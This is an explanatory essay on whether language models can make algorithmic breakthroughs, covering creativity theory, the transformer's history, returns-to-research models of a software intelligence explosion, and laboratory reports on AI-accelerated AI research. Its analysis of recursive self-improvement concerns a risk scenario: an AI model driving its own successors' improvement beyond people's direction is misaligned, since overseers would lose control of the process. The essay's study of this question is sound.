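# Can language models make algorithmic breakthroughs, or is human insight still needed?

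## The disputed claim and what counts as a breakthrough

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work people do to build AI systems: thinking of a change to a training method, writing the code, running the experiment and interpreting the result. Much of the interest in it concerns a loop, usually called bootstrapping or recursive self-improvement, in which models that can do enough of this work help to produce more capable models, which then do the work better. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that sorts AI agents' edits by what they change, treats the training algorithm as central to this loop because a better algorithm improves every later training run, including the one that produces the next agent.

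Objectors accept that models write code, tune settings and recombine published methods, often faster than people do, but they deny that this is enough. They believe that the field has advanced through a few decisive ideas, that such ideas come from human insight, and that an automated research loop without that insight would use up people's existing ideas and then stall.

The exchange runs together three questions:

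- Can language models make breakthroughs?
- Does bootstrapping need breakthroughs?
- Which parts of research still depend on people?

Whether models can make breakthroughs is a separate question from whether bootstrapping needs them. If a model found an important new method in mathematics, that would answer the first question but leave the second open. Many small improvements to the present recipe (large neural networks that learn from text and then by reinforcement learning) might add up to enough, depending on the returns to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. So even if the objectors are right that models make no breakthroughs, they would still have to show that bootstrapping needs breakthroughs before concluding that it will stall. People may also stay necessary for reasons that have little to do with insight,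 such as deciding which problems deserve a large budget and judging results that no program can score.

### Models, agents and automatic tests

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, the network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Its error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word or fragment that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. An optimiser then moves each weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and this repeats over trillions of words. In a later stage, the model writes answers, people or programs score them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more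 likely.

A research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, writing code, running experiments, reading the results and trying again. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research*, used a very simple version of this loop, built around a small training program that the researcher Andrej Karpathy had published. In each cycle, the agent proposes an idea and edits the program to implement it. The edited program trains a small model on a fixed compute budget and measures its loss on validation text. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it in the next cycle. Otherwise, it returns to the previous version. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, ran for a hundred cycles each, and each kept between 22 and 28 of its hundred proposals.

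The measurement at the end of that cycle is an automatic test, a program that scores a candidate solution without human judgement. Examples include a timer, which shows whether one piece of code runs faster than another, and a proof checker, which confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from the last. An agent can easily run such a test thousands of times, but the test covers only what its designer chose to measure. A proof checker can establish that a theorem is true, but not whether it is worth proving. *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation RAND, argues that the hard part of research is producing interesting results, since new results that are merely correct are fairly easy to produce.

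### What a better method is worth

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same result with less computation, or a better result with the same computation. Suppose a laboratory uses 100 units of computation to train a model to a loss of 2.0, then finds a method that needs only 25. It can save the other 75 units, or use all 100 with the new method to get a model that would have needed 400 units, four times as much, with the old one.

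The laboratory measured the saving at a loss of 2.0 but is now relying on it at a lower loss, where the new method may save less. Quadrupling the budget also improves the model by less than a factor of four. If each doubling of the budget removes a tenth of the gap between the present loss and the best attainable one, two doublings remove 19 per cent of it (1 − 0.9²).

The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is a real example of a gain of this size. It first appeared as a way to translate sentences. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) reported that it beat every earlier single model at translating English into French. By the paper's rough estimates, training the larger version of the transformer took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, about a fifth of the 1.2 × 10²⁰ used for its closest single-model rival. Since the transformer also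 translated better, matching its rival's quality must have taken even fewer operations.

For a laboratory's budget, though, twenty small adjustments that together cut costs by three quarters are worth as much as one new idea with the same effect. A definition of "breakthrough" that captures what the objectors care about therefore can't rest on the size of the saving.

### Defining a qualitative breakthrough

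A qualitative breakthrough is a method that is new to the field, changes which problems can be solved or how they are posed, and becomes a basis for later work. This definition excludes rediscoveries, even clever ones, as well as more efficient ways of doing what the field was already doing and striking new methods that later work doesn't build on.

In this dispute, insight means producing or recognising the idea behind a breakthrough method before a test has shown that the method works. A method can count as a breakthrough regardless of how someone found it, so a blind search that tried a billion programs might produce one without any insight.

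Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist, spent much of her career on that attempt. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are both novel and valuable, and says it takes three forms. Combining joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploring means searching a "conceptual space", a style of thought with its own rules, for something that the rules always allowed but nobody had noticed. Transforming means altering or dropping one of the rules, so that people can have ideas the old rules excluded. Her standard example is the chemist August Kekulé, who proposed that benzene was a ring, which broke the rule that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms. *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the introduction to her book *The Creative Mind*, compares exploration to turning off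 the motorway onto a lane that the map already shows, and the deepest transformations to re-routing the motorway.

She also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to history. A schoolgirl who works out one of Euclid's theorems on her own has been creative only in the first sense. Progress in AI depends on ideas that are new to history, since a field gains nothing from a method it already has. But an idea that is new only to the person or model that produced it can still be good evidence of ability, if we know what that person or model had already encountered. This is usually easy to find out for a schoolgirl, but not for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

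These categories do not neatly separate models, which would combine and explore, from people, who would transform. Some recent work comes close to treating the categories as properties of a procedure. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey, sorts techniques by their main mechanism, on the expectation that recombining concepts will yield combinational creativity and challenging assumptions will approach transformational creativity. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) defines the categories as search operations. Exploring changes the candidate solution under the current rules, and transforming changes the rules about which solutions are admissible. These are reasonable ways to describe a procedure, but they are little evidence of whether its products matter.

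In Boden's account, a single set of rules serves several purposes. In *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins (2006) separated the rules that define the space, the rules by which a particular creator moves through it, and the rules that assign value. This separation reveals two awkward cases. An idea inside the existing space may be so hard to reach that finding it matters more than many transformations. Someone may also change the rules of the space and admit only one new idea, of no great interest. Wiggins also argued that transforming a space amounts to exploring the larger space of possible rules.

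Boden replied that transformation alters some of the starting rules, while exploration leaves them alone. That distinction is reasonable, but she conceded in the same article that no clear line separates the two, because any change of rule, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before. She added that the vast majority of historically new work by professional scientists is exploratory. If so, a model that could only explore would still be doing the kind of work that most scientists do most of the time.

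Measuring how deep a transformation goes shows how much it upends a field, but not whether it improves it. In *Transformational Creativity in Science*, Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025) draw a field as a graph in which each rule points to the assumptions it relies on, with the axioms, which presuppose nothing, at the bottom. The "transformative potential" of a rule is the number of other rules that depend on it. They prove that the maximum always falls on an axiom, because whatever depends on a rule also depends on the assumption beneath it, and that assumption has the rule itself as one more dependent. This explains why moving the centre of the universe from the Earth to the Sun forced astronomers to redo so much else. But because the measure only counts dependent rules, replacing an axiom with nonsense has the same transformative potential as replacing it with the truth.

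### Changes to the run and changes to the learning

A more practical distinction for AI research is between changes to how a training run is carried out and changes to how the model learns. Chi and colleagues give four families of each. Run-level changes concern how long training lasts, settings such as the learning rate (how far the optimiser moves the weights at each step), which saved versions of the model to keep, and how much trainable capacity to add and where. Learning-level changes concern the loss, the supervision the model learns from, the rule for updating the weights, and the training data.

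The length of an edit doesn't show which kind it is. Chi and colleagues point out that one changed line can replace a learning rule, while a thousand can leave the training procedure unchanged. The size of the gain doesn't show this either. In the transformer paper, Vaswani and colleagues varied their design piece by piece and recorded the effect on BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human reference translations. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and setting its rate, a single number, to zero lowered the score by 1.2 points. Replacing their whole scheme for representing word order lowered it by only 0.1.

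The run-level and learning-level lists also lack an obvious place for architecture, the internal layout of the network, beyond the amount and placement of capacity. The transformer, the most important change of the past decade, was a new architecture trained on standard data sets with an existing update rule, so it was not clearly a learning-level change. The distinction is useful for telling tuning from algorithm design, but "learning-level" does not mean "breakthrough", and most learning-level changes are forgettable.

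### Five cases

A well-chosen learning rate may halve the computation in a training run, but it is clearly not a new method, because it only changes the value of an existing setting.

Adam, an update rule from 2014, is harder to classify. For each weight, it keeps a running average of recent gradients (the slopes that show how the loss responds to that weight) and a running average of their squares. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, which gives every weight its own step size. Earlier optimisers already contained both ingredients, but Adam was new as a method. It is plainly learning-level, and a great deal of later work relies on it, including the transformer. But it is doubtful whether Adam changed which problems researchers could solve. It mostly made training faster and less dependent on careful tuning, so it counts as a breakthrough only on a generous reading.

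FlashAttention, from 2022, speeds up attention, the central operation of a transformer. It works through the calculation in blocks that fit into the chip's fastest memory, which greatly reduces slow transfers to and from main memory. The output is the same as before, so Chi and colleagues class it as systems engineering. The method doesn't change how the model learns, but it made much longer texts practical, and a researcher who could not previously train on whole books might well say that it changed which problems she could solve. Although it is a major engineering advance, it is weak evidence about anyone's ability to invent learning algorithms.

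To train a language model on human preferences, laboratories usually trained a separate network to predict which of two answers people would like better, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers with high predicted scores. In 2023, "Direct Preference Optimization" showed mathematically that the language model can do the separate network's job itself, so one loss is enough. This loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a frozen copy of the model. The change takes little code, but it turns a reinforcement-learning problem into something close to ordinary classification, and many variants followed. The method therefore meets the definition of a breakthrough within preference training, though it did not make a new kind of model possible.

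The transformer meets the definition more clearly than any of these, and its history shows that a breakthrough may not look like one at the time.

### How the transformer came about

In 2014 the standard neural approach to translation used two recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time, and after each word it updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that summarizes what it has read so far. One network read the source sentence and passed its summary to the other, which produced the translation. The summary had the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty.

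Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this fixed length was a bottleneck, so they kept the hidden state for every source word. Before writing each word of the translation, their system scores how relevant each source word is, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the states. The context for output word *i* is *cᵢ* = Σⱼ *αᵢⱼhⱼ*, where *hⱼ* is the state for source word *j* and *αᵢⱼ* is its weight. This method, called attention, raised the BLEU score from 17.82 to 26.75 with training sentences of up to 50 words, and quality no longer collapsed on long sentences. An older phrase-based system, without a neural network, still scored 33.30 on the same test. Bahdanau and colleagues described their method as an extension of the existing design, and the networks that read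 the source and wrote the translation both remained recurrent.

Recurrence also slowed training. Each hidden state depends on the one before, so a computer has to calculate them in order. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, and that adding processors does not avoid this. Vaswani and colleagues removed recurrence in 2017 with the transformer, in which every position in a sentence attends directly to the others. The number of steps that must happen in sequence within a layer therefore no longer grows with the length of the text. However, the transformer has to compare all pairs of positions, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the length, and it needs an added signal to mark word order.

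Most of the transformer's parts already existed. Attention came from 2014 work on machine translation, and "Attention Is All You Need" cites four earlier uses of self-attention, in which a sequence attends to itself. Residual connections, layer normalisation, dropout and Adam were all established techniques. Some earlier translation systems had also replaced recurrence with convolutions, which combine neighbouring positions. The new step was to rely on attention alone, with some refinements that made this work well. In Boden's terms, the transformer is both a combination of familiar parts and a transformation, since it drops recurrence, which had defined most models of its kind. Choosing between the two labels would not help explain why it mattered.

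According to the paper's note on who did what, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention and began the effort to evaluate the idea, while Niki Parmar tuned and evaluated "countless model variants". Uszkoreit's proposal was an insight in the sense defined above, a bet that came before the evidence, but the breakthrough also needed the tuning.

One reviewer, on the NIPS 2017 page for *Attention Is All You Need*, called it a "quite strikingly different approach" and praised it for removing the serial bottleneck. But the reviewer was praising a better way to convert one sequence into another. The paper's experiments covered translation and grammatical parsing, and its conclusion announced plans to try images, audio and video. It became clear only from 2018 onwards, as researchers trained larger and larger transformers on ordinary text, that removing recurrence had opened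 the way to general-purpose language models.

### What a test of a model would have to show

No benchmark that ends within a day can certify a breakthrough, because the definition depends partly on what other people do afterwards. A translation test in 2017 would have shown that the transformer gained about two BLEU points on English to German and took less computation to train, but those gains were only a small part of why it mattered. Boden observed that people may take many years to recognise the ideas that a transformed space makes possible. A test of a model can therefore at most identify candidates, and since human ideas face the same delay, sceptics should not count the lack of an immediate verdict against machines in particular.

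Automatic tests are still of some use here, because existing standards can measure the value of a new idea. Wiggins noted that Kekulé's ring was an improvement by standards chemists already held, because it explained the data better. Translation scores similarly showed the value of the transformer. But such tests cannot show how widely a new idea will apply.

Any claim of novelty also needs a fixed starting point. *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (2024) argues that one can distinguish transformation from well-prepared exploration only after deciding where the preparation ends. For a language model, the preparation includes its training text, its instructions and the code it began with. Measurements that skip this step can be badly misleading. Zhao and colleagues counted a proposal as historically novel unless the model's visible reasoning tied it to a specific outside source, and by that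 standard 85 to 94 per cent of proposals from four models qualified. But a model can use a well-known technique without mentioning its source, so the figures show how rarely the models cited sources and are no evidence that the ideas were historically new.

The standard has to be the same for people and models. A critic who dismisses a model's method because its parts were already in the literature would have to dismiss the transformer for the same reason. The critic may fairly ask whether the combination was new and whether it changed what the field could do. Some disagreement on these questions will remain. Boden traced many arguments about creativity to disagreements about value, and according to RAND's commentary, it will often be hard to work out after the fact how much credit for a discovery belongs to the model.

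Better records would make it easier to assign credit. An evaluator can write down who chose the problem, who designed the test and who first noticed that the result was important. The evaluator can also have the agent predict, before each experiment, which idea will work and why, and then compare those predictions with the results to tell insight from lucky search.

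## The argument that models can build more capable successors

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave an early version of the argument for bootstrapping in 1965. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to Good's certainty. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, machines that design better machines may still progress more and more slowly.

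More recent versions of the argument start from a less extreme assumption. In 2025, Forethought, a research organisation that studies how very capable AI might change the world, published *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* The paper starts with AI systems that could replace any remote worker in research and development at a leading AI company. It then examines what would happen if the stock of computer chips stayed fixed and only the software improved.

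These systems would not have to be smarter than the best human researchers, because there would be so many of them. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained it can run a great many copies. Forethought estimated hundreds of thousands of copies for the largest models of early 2025, and many millions within a few years. But each copy might do much less work than a researcher. If a system needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies do the work of a few thousand experts. Forethought expects the thinking time needed to fall soon after full automation, as the systems become more efficient.

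In September 2026 more than twenty researchers endorsed a similar argument, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports their main claims that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less, and that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI systems will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that they also called an intelligence explosion far from certain and listed what might prevent it, including scarce computation, diminishing returns and slow training runs.

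### The premises

The argument that these writers share has four premises:

1. Language models can do AI research work, and will do a growing share of it.
2. More research work produces better algorithms.
3. Better algorithms produce models that are better at research work, or cheaper to run in large numbers.
4. Improvements do not become harder to find so quickly that they cancel out the extra work.

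If all four are true, progress speeds up even without more staff or more chips.

Few people now dispute that models do some research work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026 describes agents that write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments. In some projects, they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

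It is less clear that the improvements make models better at research. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys systems that revise their own code, memory or training data. Some kept useful changes, and in limited settings a few became better at producing the next change. Wen concludes that existing studies do not yet establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

The list also omits a premise, that AI can supply the insight research needs. Forethought assumes a system that can replace *any* remote researcher, including the one who would have proposed the transformer. This is legitimate because Forethought is asking what would follow from full automation, but it matters when someone cites today's models as evidence that the process has begun. Today's models do much of the coding and some of the experiments. Concluding that this will lead to a lasting acceleration requires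 assuming either that improvements to current methods will be enough or that the improved models will find the next breakthroughs.

Sceptics have to deny both, and evidence that present models lack insight is not enough, because the argument allows later models to acquire it.

### Returns to research

Forethought illustrates the premise about returns with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double software efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, two researchers need three months for the first of these, and four researchers need four and a half months for the second. Progress keeps slowing because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second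 doubling takes a month and a half and the third just over a month. The times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

The general version needs one equation. Let *R* be the total research done so far, *S* the efficiency of the software, and *r* the returns to research, so that

*S* = *R*ʳ.

To double *S*, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. If automated labour grows in proportion to *S*, each doubling also has twice as much labour available, so it takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. This factor is below 1 when *r* is above 1, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and slows down when *r* is below 1.

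Here are the results if the first doubling takes a year:

| | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 1.19 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 4.8 years | 1 year | 4 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 24.6 years | 10 years | 6.3 years |
| Time for a hundredfold gain | 11.4 years | 6.6 years | 4.9 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. A fairly small difference in *r* can change the time this takes from six years to twenty-five. With *r* fixed at 1.2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about nine years, which is impossible, so *r* cannot stay fixed for ever.

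Progress can also be fast before it fizzles out. Forethought calculates that if automation has already cut the first doubling to a month, an *r* of 0.7 would still give a gain of about thirtyfold in just under a year, before progress became much slower. Whether *r* is above or below 1 determines how the process ends, but progress over the next year or two may depend more on how quickly the process starts.

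### A ceiling on the present recipe

Suppose that the present recipe can yield at most a hundredfold gain in efficiency, or 6.6 doublings, from the point where automation begins. As the table shows, models would reach this ceiling after 4.9 years if *r* were 1.2 and after 11.4 years if it were 0.8. If *r* were 2, they would reach it after 3.1 years, but they still could not pass it. In practice the slowdown would be more gradual, because *r* would fall towards zero as the possible improvements ran out.

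A new idea can raise the ceiling, for example by making another tenfold gain in efficiency possible. At an *r* of 1.2, continuing along the same curve, the models would achieve that gain in about sixteen months. Further gains would then require another such idea. If people supplied one every ten years, efficiency would rise tenfold per decade in the long run, however good the models were at everything else.

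Forethought argues that there is no good reason to expect the limits of AI capability to be only slightly above the first fully automated researchers. Humans are presumably not the most intelligent beings possible, only the first on Earth intelligent enough to do science. The first automated researchers will also probably need orders of magnitude more computation for their training than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests a lot of room for improvement. These arguments give good reason to think that much better software is possible on the same chips, but weaker reason to think that current methods lead to it. A sceptic can accept that the brain uses a far more efficient method of learning than current AI does, and still object that someone has to discover such a method.

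Much therefore depends on what the models can do by the time current methods stop yielding gains. If they can find the next method themselves, they can keep improving their successors. Otherwise, progress stalls until people find it, and the models then exploit it very quickly. Even if sceptics are right that models never find a breakthrough, current methods might still take them far enough to change the world enormously. A hundredfold gain in efficiency, for example, would let a company with ten thousand automated researchers run a million.

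Ceilings can also apply to one part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a network's arithmetic on a chip. A kernel that already runs at half of the chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Similarly, if a training process has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls by half and no further. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven help to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates while the easy component improves, then stalls unless AI also starts to speed up the bottleneck.

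### What the returns have been

Forethought estimated *r* by comparing how fast algorithms improved in several fields with how fast the research effort grew. For image recognition, the research group Epoch AI had estimated *r* at 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other fields ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Forethought adjusted these figures upwards to a range of roughly 1 to 4 because they leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run.

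The inputs to the estimate of *r* are unreliable. Epoch measured research effort by counting researchers, but a field that doubles in size may not double its supply of good ideas. The upward adjustments, each of which might double *r*, are closer to educated guesses than to measurements. More seriously, the supply of chips available to researchers kept growing throughout the period, so some of the progress credited to people may have come from the chips. Forethought lowered its range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for this. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the top it takes about 30 per cent less time. The premise about returns might be true, but the historical evidence is too weak to establish it.

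Using a more direct method, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and total research effort have both grown about threefold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates gives an *r* of 1, the boundary between progress slowing down and speeding up.

### Where past gains came from

Forethought left open whether growing hardware had made past advances such as the transformer possible. Eight months later, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) partly answered this question. It also provided the best available evidence on whether progress came from many small improvements or a few large ones.

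Gundlach and colleagues tried to account, one innovation at a time, for an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small transformer, replaced a modern component with its older equivalent, and measured how much more computation the network then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual figures predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older kind of network, but the components together produced only a 7.9-fold gain. Even after adding generous published estimates for innovations they did not test, such as better data, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at this small scale.

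They suspected that some innovations are worth more in larger training runs. To check, they trained transformers of up to 29 million weights alongside LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The gap between a modern transformer and one stripped of most improvements made since 2017 barely changed with scale.

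Extending these trends to the training budgets of 2023 gave a total gain of about 3,360, made up as follows:

- The move from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352.
- A better balance between the size of the network and the amount of training text contributed 3.7.
- All the other innovations they counted contributed 2.6 between them.

On a logarithmic scale, which suits these factors because they multiply, the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the gain, and the transformer and the rebalancing together account for 88 per cent. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that future progress may similarly depend on finding fundamentally new architectures.

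The objectors would have predicted this, and it gives a rough idea of how much a fixed recipe yields. Once the transformer existed, rebalancing it and adding every smaller innovation in the study produced a gain of less than tenfold (3.7 × 2.6). A factor of about 6.5 in the original 22,000 is still unexplained. Even if all of it came from small improvements of the same kind, the total gain would be about sixtyfold.

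I don't think the result is strong enough to carry the objectors' case alone, however.

The figure of 352 is extrapolated from very small networks to training runs that used vastly more computation, although the large innovations still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the key trend by 25 per cent in either direction. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had spent years tuning them, as they did with transformers. The study stops in 2023, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this reinforcement learning is equivalent to a tenfold gain in training computation.

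The rebalancing also counts against the view that only deep ideas matter. In 2020, researchers published a rule for dividing a computation budget between a larger network and more training text. In 2022, another team ran more careful experiments and found that the rule favoured network size too heavily. The correction was a run-level change, since it altered the network's capacity and the length of training, but it contributed more than all the smaller innovations combined. Given enough chips, a research agent could probably run systematic experiments of this sort.

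Progress in other fields has been smoother. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes Grace's 2013 review of chess, Go, physics simulation and other areas, which found mostly incremental improvements that formed a fairly smooth curve over the years. Grace advised treating her estimates as optimistic, since people tend to study problems that are progressing quickly and are easy to measure. Language models may be an unusual case, with one exceptionally large innovation in a short history.

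The dependence on scale also affects *r*. A 22,000-fold gain is more than fourteen doublings, while a hundredfold gain is fewer than seven, so researchers confined to small computers would have seen less than half as many doublings from the same ideas. That fits Forethought's decision to halve its estimate of *r* for a world with fixed hardware. The comparison is imperfect because a laboratory that stopped buying chips today would remain at a very large scale, where it already has the transformer's advantage. It would lose the extra benefit that growing budgets used to add each year.

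### The limit set by experiments

Automated researchers need chips for their experiments as well as for their thinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only a tenth of its research computation for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips could think of far more experiments than they could run.

The obvious remedy is to test ideas on small models. If a test at a thousandth of full scale needs a thousandth of the computation, a laboratory can try a thousand ideas with the computation used by one full-sized run. Forethought points out that OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. Better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs, and automated researchers could catch bugs before a run begins and stop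 it once the result is clear.

This works only if the ranking of ideas at small scale holds at large scale, and Gundlach and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it always does. Of the two large innovations they study, the transformer already had a clear advantage in small networks, so a small-scale test would have picked it out, though without revealing how large the advantage would become. The other is a new rule for balancing network size and the amount of training text. It gives results similar to the old rule's in the range where researchers first tested them, and the two diverge only in larger runs, so a small-scale test would have missed the difference. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might do harm at small scale but help at large scale. An agent that keeps only what lowers a small model's loss would discard such methods.

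Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as with making a trained model run faster, and least where it takes many, as with new architectures. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about where the large gains come from, AI will help least with the work that produces them. More capable models might overcome this limit by reasoning about why a method should scale, which is close to what people in this dispute call insight.

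Training time is a separate limit. The largest training runs take months, and a better algorithm does not produce better automated researchers until a run has finished. Forethought replies that a laboratory can use part of any efficiency gain to shorten training. After a thirtyfold gain, for example, it could make the run three times shorter and still train with ten times as much effective computation. Training time would then delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent one, provided that efficiency keeps improving.

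### The laboratories' own records

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much of their research AI does. The September paper cites Anthropic's index, in which the share of research and development work that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A quarter of the work may account for much more or much less than a quarter of the next model's improvement.

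Staff surveys have problems too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that a survey Anthropic had used in its February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted that people tend to give poorly calibrated answers to surveys like this.

A better measure is how fast the models improve. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in August that it did not believe it had reached this threshold. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more in its system card for Claude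 Opus 5.5, published in September.

METR then spent eleven weeks examining the question using internal data, and published its findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the central finding that scores on an index of many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appears to have crossed its threshold already. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing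 said only that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.

This is the strongest evidence so far that the first three premises all hold in a real laboratory, but the figure is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent.

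The staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. If they were right, a large gain in labour productivity has produced a much smaller gain in progress, as one would expect if experiments were the bottleneck. But they may have been wrong, or the gain may be too recent to have affected the models yet. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

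A single doubling of the pace is not the same as a self-sustaining loop. Anthropic's chip supply kept growing during the period, although faster growth in chips doesn't explain the change. Cunningham and colleagues, whose lead author also works at METR, estimated what a self-sustaining loop would require. They calculate that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. With *r* at 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research. To sustain the pace, those 4.5 points must therefore make research roughly twice as productive, a gain of about 15 per cent per point. Using engineers' reports, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is around 9 per cent per point and rising. At 9 per cent, each doubling would take about a third longer than the last.

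They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it is easy to overturn. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times for the whole process of building a model. With that figure, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7 per cent, which would mean the loop already sustains itself. On the other hand, OpenAI's use of AI in its own research has grown so quickly that total research effort may be rising much faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. Their estimate also predates METR's findings about Anthropic's unreleased models.

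OpenAI has published more detailed figures on individual tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) summarises a report OpenAI published in November. Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for work of four to eight hours. About two thirds of the longer tasks still failed or needed help. The agents handled 79 per cent of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25 per cent of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI cautioned that some of the improvement may reflect which tasks its researchers chose to delegate.

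In the same report, researchers on the main training stage of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every idea they considered central and models with helping to implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers on the same stage described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with identifying key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named, for both models.

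In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described METR's conclusion in similar terms: AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The OpenAI accounts are recollections from a few people, and it is hard to say who had an idea that emerged from a conversation. Neither company has published the ideas, so outsiders cannot judge whether any of them was a breakthrough or a good adjustment to existing methods.

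## What skilled workers report at the edge of their fields

Many skilled workers outside the AI laboratories say, much as OpenAI's researchers did, that models write routine code and search the literature well but contribute little to the hard part of their work. Some conclude that models will not be able to build better models without people. Their accounts are mostly credible, but they are not enough to support that conclusion.

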